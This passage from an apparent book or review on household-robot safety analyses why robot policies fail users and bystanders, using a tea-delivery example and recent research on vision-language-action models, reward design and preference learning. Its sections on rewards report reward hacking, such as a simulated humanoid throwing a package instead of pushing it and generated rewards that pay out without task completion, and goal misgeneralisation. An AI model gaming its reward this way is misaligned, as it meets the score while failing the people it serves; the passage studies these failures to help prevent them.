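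The human mover in the contract example is also evidence that acceptability doesn't reduce to intent. A person hired to carry boxes walks round the vase even if the contract doesn't mention it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this by implied terms, which are obligations that law and custom add to what the parties wrote. Some of these terms match what the employer would have said if asked. But law and custom can also add obligations that the employer never thought of or would have preferred to leave out, so not all implied terms come from the employer's intent.

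### Failing the user as a way of being unacceptable

It is also possible to argue in the other direction, and treat intent as a special case of acceptability:

1. Behaviour is acceptable only if the robot may reasonably impose it on everyone it affects.
2. The user is one of those people, and often the one most affected.
3. A robot may not reasonably impose on a user behaviour that goes against what she meant.
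4. So behaviour that fails the user's intent is unacceptable.

The first two premises follow from the definition of acceptability, which covers owners as well as bystanders. A robot's wrongful refusal to fetch its owner's medication can therefore be unacceptable.

The third premise is too strong, however. Suppose the owner tells the robot to put the mug of scalding tea into a toddler's hands, and the robot refuses. Refusing goes against what she meant. If that made it unacceptable, the robot would have no acceptable option, since obeying would be unacceptable too, yet refusing is plainly right.

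The same problem arises in run 7, even though the request isn't bad. The robot can't find a safe route, so it puts the tea back on the counter. Tsai and colleagues call this "safe non-completion", where the task fails but the protection holds, and they want evaluations to distinguish it from unsafe failures and unnecessary refusals. Under the third premise, putting the tea back and carrying it over the visitor's lap would both be unacceptable, so an engineer who used acceptability to choose between them would lose the main reason to prefer the safe one.

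The natural reply is to weaken the premise to "a robot may not fail a legitimate request without good reason". This excuses the robot in the toddler and blocked-route cases but still covers run 3, where it had no good reason to put the mug by the wrong hand. However, the owner's complaint in run 3 is that the robot did its job badly, and calling that unacceptable applies the same word to a slightly misplaced mug and a scald. A defender could accept this and treat acceptability as a matter of degree, with run 3 near the mild end, but "unacceptable" would then no longer be reserved for behaviour that people shouldn't have to tolerate at all.

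Even if one accepts the wider definition, it saves engineers no work, because they still have to find out what the user meant before they can decide whether the robot failed a legitimate request. They can't learn which of her hands was free from a principle of fairness or a survey of her guests. The two kinds of failure also differ in who can excuse them. The owner can excuse the robot for misplacing her mug, but she can't excuse it on behalf of a visitor it frightened.

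### Three other ways of dividing the failures

Other researchers divide the problem differently. Kim and colleagues distinguish three kinds of safety. Action safety means keeping physical movement within defined constraints, such as limits on force. Decision safety means choosing behaviour that suits the context, for example, not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. Human-centred safety means conforming to people's intent, norms and expectations. Sinha and colleagues sort risks into contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors. Quartey asks whether the robot understood what the user meant (intent), whether its actions had the intended effects (action), and whether its internal picture of the world still matches reality (world).

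Runs 5, 3 and 2 each fail exactly one of the three requirements, so they make a convenient test. Applying the definitions in each work gives these placements:

| Failure | Kim and colleagues | Sinha and colleagues | Quartey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 5: harmless tilt past the limit | Action safety | Contextual hazard, but only if a 17-degree tilt counts as an unsafe state | Action, if the robot tracks tilt; otherwise no clear place |
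| Run 3: mug by the wrong hand | Human-centred safety | Misalignment | Intent if the robot misunderstood her; action if it missed the spot |
| Run 2: hot mug over the visitor's lap | Decision safety for the danger; human-centred safety for the visitor's fright | Contextual hazard for the danger; misalignment for the fright | World, if the robot's map shows an empty sofa; otherwise no clear place |

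The division by Kim and colleagues helps decide what sort of mechanism can catch a failure. Software can check a joint limit in milliseconds, while judging whether a plan is sensible takes slower reasoning. But grouping intent with norms obscures who would object to a failure. In their proposed design, misread requests and broken norms go to the same checkpoint, which blocks the plan and has the robot replan or ask the user for clarification. Asking works well when the robot is unsure which hand is free, but poorly when its route crosses the visitor's lap, because the owner may say she doesn't mind even if the visitor does. They also define human-centred safety partly by how people perceive the robot, which is closer to acceptance than to acceptability.

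Sinha and colleagues classify risks by their source, so their scheme can separate cases that look identical in a log. If the owner sends the mug over the visitor's lap as a cruel joke, the trajectory may be the same as in run 2, but the cause is deliberate misuse, which a better camera won't prevent. Correctness, intent and acceptability give the same three verdicts whether the owner was malicious or thoughtless. But a list of hazards has no obvious place for a broken rule that endangers nobody. Someone still has to record run 5, either because the next mug may be full or because the rule needs changing.

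Quartey's three questions help to locate a fault. Suppose the owner had told the robot to keep away from the visitor, and the mug still passed over his lap. The robot may have misinterpreted the instruction, its arm may have swung wider than planned, or its map may have dated from before he sat down. Each fault needs a different repair, and the verdict "unacceptable" doesn't indicate which fault occurred. However, none of the three questions covers bystanders. If the owner gives no instruction about the visitor, a robot can interpret her request correctly, move as planned, keep its map up to date and still carry scalding tea over him.

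Sinha and colleagues also describe how a robot may behave correctly for the wrong internal reasons, a problem that judging trajectories one at a time can't reveal. In run 1 the robot goes behind the sofa, and all three verdicts are favourable. It may have chosen that route because a person was sitting on the sofa, or because the people who demonstrated the task always walked that way. If the owner pushes the sofa against the wall, the robot will still keep the tea away from her guest only if it was acting for the first reason.

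## Why learning from demonstrations separates the three requirements

An operator who steers a robot round a seated guest doesn't have to write a rule about carrying hot drinks over laps. This is much of the appeal of demonstrations. But it is still difficult to show that the learned behaviour matches the intent, as Burton and colleagues point out.

This is hard because recordings show what people did but not which parts of it mattered. Burton and colleagues report that carmakers handle this problem partly by confining learned components to narrow functions with a limited effect on safety, and by adding parallel sensors and plausibility checks. A VLA model is hard to confine this way because one network covers everything from the words of the request to the movement of the arm.

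### Two policies that fit the same recordings

Suppose operators record thousands of chores in kitchens, and when a full mug is on the counter, the instruction is almost always "bring the tea". A policy that uses both the picture and the instruction can fit these recordings, but so can a policy that brings the tea whenever it sees a full mug. The two behave differently only when the owner makes an unusual request, such as "pour that tea away". The second policy would carry the mug, keeping it level, to the table beside her. This would meet the manufacturer's specification and would not bother any guests, but it would be the opposite of what she meant.

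Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, work out how little the second policy loses in training. Let $v$ be what the robot sees, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. The entropy $H(a \mid v)$ is the average uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows what the robot sees. After enough training, the loss of a policy that uses both inputs approaches $H(a \mid v, \ell)$, and the loss of a policy that uses only the images approaches $H(a \mid v)$. The gap between these is the information that the instruction adds about the action, and there are two ways to write it:

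$$H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell) \;=\; H(\ell \mid v) - H(\ell \mid v, a).$$

The last term can't be negative, so the gap is at most $H(\ell \mid v)$, the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known. If that uncertainty is no more than a small number $\epsilon$, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{both}} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{images}} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{both}} + \epsilon.$$

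In the tea example, suppose 99% of the pictures with a full mug come with "bring the tea" and 1% with "pour it away". The remaining uncertainty is $0.99 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.99} + 0.01 \log_2 100$, or about 0.08 bits. A policy that never uses the instruction therefore has a training loss at most 0.08 bits higher than one that does, even though it would bring the tea 99 times out of 100 when someone asks it to pour the tea away. If the two requests were equally common, the gap could reach one bit.

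The bound shows that this visual shortcut adds little training loss, but not that training will settle on it. Xu and colleagues argue, without proof, that it will, because a policy with one input is simpler and training from random starting values favours the simpler solution.

Experiments show how far a policy can get without instructions. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a VLA model on images alone and compared it with the same kind of model trained on images and instructions. They used RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, and the four task suites of LIBERO, the simulated tabletop benchmark:

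| Tasks | Success with images only | Success with instructions too |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa (24 tasks) | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO-Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the first three LIBERO suites, each scene goes with one task, so a policy can infer the instruction from the picture. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share a scene, so the picture leaves about 3.3 bits of uncertainty ($\log_2 10$) over which task is intended. A policy without instructions then succeeds about as often as it would by picking a task at random.

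More varied data also make the shortcut less useful. On two large collections of real robot recordings, the image-only model's training loss was 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the full model. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable, though the first is about 60% higher. When they ran the image-only model in simulated scenes that looked different from the recordings, it almost never succeeded.

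### Instructions as cues for familiar movements

The image-only results show that a policy can pass many tests without instructions, but a policy trained with instructions may still use them. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the instruction or the scene and see whether the movement changes.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested robot models with changed instructions and scenes. The standard LIBERO tests repeat the training tasks, with objects shifted by amounts too small to see. When the researchers replaced the instruction to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket with the string "xxx", the arm made nearly the same movement. When they removed the bottle, the gripper still closed where the bottle usually stood. Models that completed over 90% of the standard tasks completed almost none when objects changed places or the task itself changed. The main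 exception was π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, which still succeeded in 38% of LIBERO-Goal episodes with rearranged objects.

Instructions do affect the robot's behaviour when the scene does not determine the task, as the bound predicts. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T model the instruction for a different task in the same LIBERO-Goal scene. The robot completed the newly named task in 92% of episodes with one version and 96% with the other.

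But an instruction can affect a robot's movement even when the policy has not learned what the user means by it. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a coffee-making task in which the robot has to grasp one of two objects, identified either by position ("top" or "bottom") or by colour ("red" or "blue"). The researchers rearranged the objects so that colours and positions were no longer paired as they had been in training. GR00T-N1.6 grasped the correct object in 100% of trials with position words and 5% with colour words.

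Guessing would have scored about 50%, so a score of 5% means that the colour words influenced the robot. During training, "red" had accompanied a downward movement, and the robot still moved down in response to "red" when the red object was at the top. A reviewer could not find this mistake in any line of code, and the policy passes every test in which the red object is at the bottom. Of the other two models, Being-H0.5 tended to grasp the upper object whatever the instruction, and π0.5 often stalled.

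*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) explains such failures by comparing two idealised policies. A grounded policy finds the object that the instruction refers to and acts on it. An instruction-keyed policy finds the most similar instruction in its training data and repeats the movements that went with it. If each instruction in the data is paired with one narrow family of movements, both policies fit the data, so training does not favour the grounded one.

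Chen and colleagues looked for signs of the instruction-keyed policy by changing LIBERO tasks, mostly so that they required a new movement, and labelling what π0.5 did in 381 attempts. In 69% of them, it carried out the original task, another task from its training, or a mixture of familiar movements. It followed the changed request at least approximately in 27%, and its behaviour was incoherent in only 4%. The robot could still use its cameras to aim. In nine attempts, the researchers swapped two objects and also shifted them. Each time, the arm reached for the wrong object, which was now roughly where the right one had been, and adjusted its reach to that object's new position.

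Some models have the information needed for the right choice but do not act on it. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined attention, which determines how much one token in a Transformer draws on another. When they moved an object, the attention from its name in the model π0.5 followed it to the new place, but the arm usually went to the old one. They then blocked two routes by which the instruction affects the action. Blocking the route through the image reduced correct reaches from 29 in 200 to none, while blocking the direct route from words to movement raised them to 64. In unchanged scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, because both routes led to the same place.

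This is also why ordinary tests miss the problem. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) found that in six of the ten LIBERO-Object tasks, the target object is in the same place in all 50 standard starting situations. They moved it by 4 to 12 cm and kept only new positions from which a separate model usually succeeded. Two models with nearly identical standard scores then performed very differently. X-VLA's success rate fell from 97.8% to 22.1%, while π0.5's fell only from 98.2% to 89.5%. Further training can widen the gap between standard and new positions without lowering the standard score. After they fine-tuned π0.5 on one task, its standard score stayed at 100%, but its success rate at the new positions dropped from 93.3% to 34.7%.

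### Data that make a shortcut expensive

If the data make the shortcut easy to learn, different data should make it harder to learn. More of the same data doesn't seem to be enough. When Chen and colleagues used between a quarter and all of the original training data, success on swapped objects and changed tasks was always at least 34 percentage points lower than on familiar ones.

The researchers did much better by adding pairs of demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements in different scenes. In simulation, they made these pairs by mirroring or shifting existing scenes, replaying the transformed movements and keeping the successful ones. They also trained on both members of a pair in the same update. With swapped objects, π0.5's average success rose from 36% to 59%. On a real arm, with 400 demonstrations for each method, success at unfamiliar positions rose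 from 3 in 40 attempts to 35 in 40.

In an early attempt that failed, Chen and colleagues mirrored some scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main objects in similar parts of the picture. Success on the unmodified tasks fell from 94% to 24%. With these pairs, the policy could no longer choose the movement from the instruction alone, but it had no clear visual cue to use instead. This reason for the failure also matters in the tea example.

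Other researchers change the training method. Lian and colleagues add a term that favours internal action signals from which a model could predict the instruction, which raised success in one set of unfamiliar simulated scenes from 55.2% to 66.5%. Xu and colleagues first train the action-producing part of the network on images alone, then add the instructions. Their best version averaged 27% on the LIBERO-PRO tests with moved objects and changed tasks, compared with 11% for π0.5 and 0% for two older models. Their derivation doesn't make clear why this works. By the same bound, adding the instruction in the second stage can lower the training loss by at most $\epsilon$, so the incentive to use it is as small as before. The evidence for the method is its results, including 28 successes in 40 attempts on a real arm with unfamiliar objects, containers and surroundings, compared with 16 for π0.5.

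Zhang and colleagues raised π0.5's success with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8% without retraining, by strengthening the route through the image and suppressing the direct one. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) reports gains for world action models, which also predict future images. Its method raised one model's average success by 46.8 percentage points on instructions that had no demonstrations. Imitation therefore does not make the shortcut unavoidable, but a team has to look for it before it can remove it.

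### One instruction for a whole episode

The owner's intent includes how the robot brings the tea, but demonstrations usually come without a description of this. At 20 images a second, a 40-second delivery produces 800 images, each with its own movement and all labelled "bring the tea". The label helps the policy tell this chore from others, but doesn't help it connect words such as "slowly" or "behind the sofa" with particular movements.

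In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLA models follow instructions about manner. They collected failed attempts at simple pick-and-place tasks in simulation and used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to generate a short correction from a video of each failure. They checked 50 of these corrections and found that 44 matched what had gone wrong.

They then reran each failed attempt from the same starting situation in three ways. One was a plain retry with a new random seed, the number that fixes the policy's chance variations. Another kept the old seed and added the correction to the instruction. The last kept the old seed and added an inverted correction, which told the robot to do the reverse, such as moving left instead of right. If the policy used the advice, the correction should rescue the most attempts and the inverted correction the fewest:

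| Models | Failures | Retry | Correction | Inverted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLA models | 390 | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two models designed to follow instructions better | 294 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

Comparing the corrections with the retry slightly favours the retry, because only the retry got a new seed, and a new seed alone can turn a failure into a success. The comparison between the two kinds of correction doesn't have this problem. For the general models, good advice turned barely more failures into successes than the opposite advice did. Constant advice during an attempt was harmful. The general models' success rate fell from 69.4% to 56.5% when a second model gave step-by-step guidance throughout.

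Park and colleagues suspected that the labels were at fault, so they changed only the labels. They divided 43,771 recorded episodes into segments and had a language model write a sentence describing the movement in each, producing about 273,000 new instructions. After training on these, the robot's path went further in the stated direction when it was given a correction than when it was given the opposite correction in about 84% of cases. The figure was about 53% for the original models and for models given the same extra training with the old labels, where chance is 50%.

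Better labels made the robots respond to directions but did not reliably help them succeed. After the new training, the corrections turned 12.1% of failures into successes, compared with 5.9% for the models trained on old labels. Retrying without a correction still did slightly better, at 14.4%. This may be partly because these tasks don't require much advice, since many failures disappear on a second try.

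Park and colleagues therefore built tasks that a robot can complete as instructed only by following the advice. In one, a transparent barrier stands on one side of a carrot, and the instruction is to approach from the other side. Some robots got the carrot, but only by passing over the barrier. In two other tasks, the robot had to grasp a named end of the carrot or put a spoon on a named half of a towel, and the models with better labels did no better than chance. Most of the new sentences had described directions of movement, and few had mentioned sides or parts of objects.

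These were short tasks with one simulated arm, and the barrier was completely invisible to the camera, which would be unusual in a home. Still, an owner who wants to protect her guest might give this kind of instruction, such as "take it round behind the sofa". A policy trained on one label per chore could then deliver the tea to the right table, within the tilt limit, but by the route she ruled out. Small talk may also cause failures. When Ide and colleagues added two ordinary but irrelevant words to standard instructions, one model's success fell by 76 percentage points.

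### No recordings of a robot that waits

Each demonstration is a recording of a person doing a task. As Jang and colleagues point out, it starts with an instruction and ends when the task is complete. Some laboratories also delete the moments when the robot stands still. The resulting training data contains no examples in which the right response was to do nothing.

They tested this implication on six models in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen. Given an empty instruction, all six moved the arm in all 200 episodes. Five completed a task nobody had requested in 30.5% to 94% of episodes. The sixth, SmolVLA, rarely completed a task but touched the stove in 198 of the 200. "Do something" and "xxx" triggered movement just as reliably. So did impossible requests such as "eat the cream cheese", after which the two GR00T models completed one of the kitchen's ordinary tasks in 61% and 73% of episodes.

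If the tea robot's owner tells her caller "just leave it on the table", a microphone may pass those words to the policy as an instruction. The robot might then deliver the mug flawlessly, meeting its specification on a task she never gave it. A rule against moving without an instruction wouldn't help, because the policy would have received one.

In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested faulty instructions by altering LIBERO tasks so that the instruction contradicted itself, named an absent object, described a false arrangement or asked for something physically impossible. Eight VLA models still completed the original task in 22.5% to 77.2% of these attempts, compared with 78.7% to 99% when the instruction was sound. Some of those completions are reasonable, since a user who asks for the bowl to the left of the plate when the only bowl is on the right may well want that bowl.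 But it is hard to argue that the user meant the original task when they asked for something impossible.

A robot that fails to complete a mistaken request may have attempted it rather than declined it. Hou and colleagues looked at cases where a model had succeeded with the sound instruction and failed with the altered one. On average, the arm still travelled 59% to 74% as far towards the original object as it had with the sound instruction, and its first 20 movements followed a similar path. They call this "Failed Persistence". The difference matters to bystanders because a robot that tries to carry tea through a blocked gap and fails may spill it.

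Prompting the models to be careful did little to help. Hou and colleagues added a prompt telling the model to check whether the task made sense and to hold back if it didn't. In π0-FAST, this lowered completions of mistaken requests by 20.8 percentage points, but it also lowered success on sound requests by 38.8 points. Jang and colleagues put "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction, and none of the six models ever stayed still. In SmolVLA, the same sentence cut success on ordinary instructions from 75.5% to 1%. These policies processed the sentence as more text for selecting a movement, not as a condition, as a chatbot might.

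Adding examples of inaction works better, within limits. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T on data in which 15% of the examples had their instruction replaced with empty, vague or random text and their recorded movement replaced with holding still. In 1,800 episodes with empty, vague or nonsense instructions, the models never completed a task and almost never touched anything, though the arm slowly drifted in many episodes. They could still follow ordinary instructions. But when the instruction named an object that wasn't there, they completed some other task in 66% to 70% of episodes, about as often as a model without the extra training. They had learned to recognise text that doesn't look like a task, but they hadn't learned to check whether a task is possible.

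A separate check on the policy's first planned movements had a similar weakness. Jang and colleagues compared these movements with those the policy would make for an empty instruction, and held the arm still if the two were nearly the same. For five models this stopped nearly all the unrequested movement, but for π0.5 it also blocked 22% of ordinary instructions. The refusal demonstrations in HazardArena gave more encouraging results. However, neither experiment covers the case where the robot should bring the tea but wait until the visitor has sat down.

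### Detours without their reasons

An operator who steers a robot behind the sofa has a reason for the detour, but the recording contains only the images and the movement. As in run 1 of the eight deliveries, the policy may have learned to keep tea away from people or only to go behind the sofa.

Applying Chen and colleagues' remedy here would mean adding recordings with an empty sofa and a direct route. These would rule out a policy that always goes behind the sofa, but not others, such as one that keeps clear of anything on the sofa, including a cushion. If the guest moved to a stool by the kitchen door, a policy that had learned only about the sofa might carry the mug straight over the guest.

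Sometimes the images don't show the operator's reason for an action. Suppose the operators knew which mugs were hot, carried those behind the sofa, and carried cold drinks straight past the guest. A hot mug can look just like a cold one, so the recordings pair the same picture with two different routes. If 70% of the mugs were hot, the policy that best fits the recordings goes behind the sofa 70% of the time, whatever is in the mug. It would carry three in ten hot drinks past the guest, although no operator ever did. Chen and colleagues had the same problem with their front-to-back scenes, where the right movement depended on something the pictures didn't make clear. More recordings of the same kind would only make the policy's estimate of the 70% more precise. The robot needs a temperature sensor, or the operators need to treat every mug as hot.

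The imitation score also doesn't depend on how the guest, or anyone else, felt about the recorded movements. If the episode ends when the task is complete, a complaint made after the mug reaches the table isn't recorded. A flinch during the delivery may appear on camera, but only as part of the image that precedes the operator's next movement. If the operator didn't notice the flinch and carried on, the policy learns to carry on after a flinch.

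The evidence for this problem is weaker than for the others. The LIBERO and RoboCasa scenes contain no people, so the experiments on shortcuts and inaction measure failures of intent much more directly than failures of acceptability. The experiments do show that policies learn accidental regularities when the data allow it, and there is no reason to think regularities involving guests are an exception.

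Engineers could record the missing information by filming deliveries with and without a guest, adding a temperature reading, keeping the camera running afterwards, and asking the guest whether the route was all right. The guest's answer would still measure acceptance, not acceptability. The engineers would also have to decide which circumstances to vary. They would deliberately record both a hot mug and a cold one only if somebody had already realised that heat matters to the person underneath, and they could then have written that into the specification.

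## Why learning from rewards and preferences separates them

A demonstration can show a detour round a guest but not the reason for it. With a reward, engineers can state the reason by taking points off when the robot hits someone, but they have to decide how many, on the same scale as the points for delivering the tea. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey mainly about language models, describes rewards as compressed versions of what people want. Here, the reward combines the owner's wishes and the guest's safety into one number, which fixes how much of one can make up for a loss of the other.

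### The price of a collision

Suppose the robot gets 10 points for delivering the tea, loses 20 for a collision that ends the trip, and gets nothing for staying in the kitchen. If a trip ends in a collision with probability $p$ and in a delivery otherwise, its expected reward is

$$10(1-p) - 20p = 10 - 30p.$$

This is above zero whenever $p$ is below one third, so a robot that maximises the reward will set out even with a 30% chance of hitting someone. Whoever chose the penalty of 20 may have thought it severe because it is twice the reward for success, but it means that two deliveries make up for one collision. Adding the points also treats the owner's benefit from getting her tea as compensation for an injury to someone else, the visitor.

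More generally, if a delivery earns $D$ points and a collision loses $C$, the robot should set out when the probability of a collision, $p$, is below $D/(D+C)$. If a delivery earns 10 points, the penalty has to be 99,990 points to keep the robot in the kitchen unless the risk is under one in 10,000. Anything the reward leaves out carries no penalty, like the water on the laptop in Bharadhwaj's example.

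Any robot that moves might hit someone, so some exchange rate between safety and task performance is unavoidable. Safety standards allow for this by referring to tolerable risk. But designers may set the rate without noticing. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, recommend calculating it. Designers pick a safe default, such as staying parked, and a risky alternative that could end well or badly. They find the probability of the bad outcome at which the reward function rates the two options equally, then compare it with the risk that people accept.

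Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars, and nine of the rewards were documented well enough for this test. Seven of the nine gave a higher score to a trip that ends in a crash halfway than to leaving the car parked. None of them demanded safer driving than the researchers' estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

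Reward shaping, in which designers add points for intermediate behaviour to speed up learning, can make a reward favour a crash that is certain to happen. Suppose the tea robot also gets 3 points for every metre it covers towards its owner. If it hits the visitor after eight metres, it scores $24 - 20 = 4$, which is more than it scores for staying in the kitchen. Thirteen of the 19 driving papers clearly used shaping of some kind, such as points for keeping to the centre of the lane. Safe versions of shaping leave the best policy unchanged. In one, the robot loses its progress points whenever a trip ends, so the collision scores $-20$ again and a delivery still scores 10.

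A heavy penalty can also teach a beginner robot never to leave the kitchen. With a penalty of 99,990 points per collision, a robot that collides on 5% of its trips loses about 4,990 points per trip on average, and staying in the kitchen can be the quickest way to improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that is already fairly good, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the robot improves. Engineers can also keep the limit out of the reward and impose it as a constraint during training, which the next chapter covers.

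### Experts and language models as reward designers

All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had used trial and error. They wrote a reward, trained a policy, watched what it did and adjusted the numbers. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied how well this works. Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, had an hour to design a reward for a simple game. In the game, an agent on a small grid has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible fed. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, it becomes thirsty at random, and the food and water are in different corners.

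Each participant chose four point values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. One participant gave 1 point for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty. Because points add up over time, the best way to collect them is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the values look sensible as grades for the four situations.

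53% of the participants submitted rewards that failed to encode the task. Most of the rewards (83%) worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners. Participants also fitted their rewards too closely to one training algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Unlike a home robot's designers, these participants knew exactly what the task was, and their whole world was a grid of at most 36 squares.

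Language models can now do much of this work. Eureka, a system from 2023, has a language model write rewards as code, trains a policy on each, and has the model revise the best ones. According to *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of tasks across 29 simulated environments. Because the rewards are code, a reviewer can also see which behaviour earned points.

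A robot can score better on a task without doing what the instruction says. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) told a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package to the target. Eureka revises its rewards using only numerical results, and a throw and a gentle push can produce similar numbers.

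Lee and colleagues' own system has GPT-5 watch videos of the trained robot and revise the reward. With an early version, the robot reached the target every time but leaned on the box with its torso, and it scored only 0.30 out of 1 for following the instruction. The system then changed the reward code so that forward movement earned points only while both hands touched the box. After several such revisions the score reached 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the human-written reward. The early version already met the specification implied by the success test, so the later revisions improved only how well the behaviour matched the intent. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, assigned these scores from video and may miss some of the same errors as GPT-5.

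Without such revision, a generated reward can be worse than none. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang et al., 2026) tested rewards written by a smaller language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, mostly on grid-world puzzles. In a puzzle where the agent has to get past lava, the agent succeeded 64% of the time with no added reward and 38% of the time with the model's first attempt at one, though results varied widely between runs. The two recurring faults were "reward flooding", in which small bonuses pile up whether or not the agent finishes the task, and misreading what the program's variables meant.

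### A right reward and a wrong goal

A robot can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a video game in which an agent gets a reward only for collecting a coin. During training, collecting the coin nearly always coincided with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to head for the end. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it in new conditions.

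Suppose the tea robot gets its 10 points only when the mug ends up beside the person who asked for it, and in training that person always sat in the armchair. One evening the visitor takes the armchair, and the owner asks for tea from the sofa. The robot may bring her tea to the visitor. This delivery would have earned no points in training, but rewards are no longer calculated once the robot is in use.

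Engineers can tell the two faults apart by scoring the bad trajectory with the original reward. Carrying a mug over the visitor's lap earns the full 10 points, so the reward needs rewriting. Delivering tea to the wrong person earns none, so the reward is fine and the robot needs to train in more varied rooms.

A few varied rooms may not be enough if training maximises the average reward. If the owner sits elsewhere in 1% of the training rooms, a policy that always goes to the armchair still averages 9.9 points out of 10. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers minimising the largest regret instead, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best possible result in a given room. The armchair policy has a regret of 10 in the unusual rooms, so training has to improve the robot's behaviour there. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when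 training approximately maximises the average reward but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods resisted it better, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. They also can't help with rooms that the simulator never produces.

It is still hard to predict which goal a policy has learned. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this by training agents to seek one object, or two in succession, and then recording which object they choose when two are present. A reward learned from people can misgeneralise too. *GIFT* (2026) warns that such a reward may reflect correlations in the training setting and give unreliable scores elsewhere.

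### What behaviour reveals about a reward

Instead of writing a reward, engineers can try to infer one from demonstrations, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. They assume that the demonstrator is maximising some unknown reward and look for one that explains the demonstrator's behaviour, but usually many rewards explain it.

Take a world with two states, in which the tea is either in the kitchen or beside the owner. A carer always takes it from the kitchen to the owner and then leaves it there. All four of these rewards explain her behaviour:

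| Reward | Tea in the kitchen | Tea beside the owner | Gain from a trip that costs a guest 5 points of discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| C | 9 | 10 | −4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −5 |

The last one fits because it makes all behaviour, including hers, equally good. The four rewards lead to different behaviour once the trip bothers somebody. Under B the robot should squeeze past the guest, and under the others it should stay in the kitchen. The robot needs to know how much discomfort to a guest the carer would accept to get the tea to the owner, but watching her reveals at most that she would rather have it there.

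A reward that somebody has written down is also only partial evidence of what they want. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and other researchers proposed in 2017, treats it that way. Booth and colleagues see support for the approach in their own results, because so many experts wrote rewards that worked in some layouts and failed in others. The inference follows Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{written}) \propto P(\text{written} \mid \text{true})\,P(\text{true}).$$

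The first factor on the right is high if the written reward would have produced behaviour the designer wanted in the rooms she had in mind.

Suppose her reward has no penalty for carrying mugs over laps. She may see nothing wrong with it, or she may think it deserves a 50-point penalty, and the two start out equally likely. If she tested the robot only in rooms with an empty sofa, the reward would have worked equally well in both cases, so the missing penalty is no evidence for either. The expected penalty for the lap route is 25 points, and if walking round the sofa loses 1 point, the robot should walk round. Now suppose there were people on the sofa in her tests, and she was nine times as likely to leave the penalty out if she saw nothing wrong as if she objected. The chance that she objects falls to 10%, but the expected penalty is still 5 points, so the robot should still walk round.

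This works only if engineers have listed "hot mug above a person" as something that might matter. Even perfect inference would recover the designer's view, not the visitor's.

### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two behaviours is better than to score either one. Because researchers can decide which options to offer, people's choices can also help show how much of one thing they would give up for another. Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) took this approach in *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, using a simulated transport robot in a factory. Thirty-one participants drew traffic rules, such as one-way roads, speed limits and areas to avoid, on a map. They then chose between two paths up to 20 times, with each path's duration and rule violations shown on screen.

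The software gives each rule a weight in seconds. If a participant prefers a 60-second path that breaks a speed limit to an 80-second path that breaks no rules, the weight of that speed limit is at most 20 seconds for them. Each choice rules out some combinations of weights, and the software stops early if all the remaining combinations lead to the same paths.

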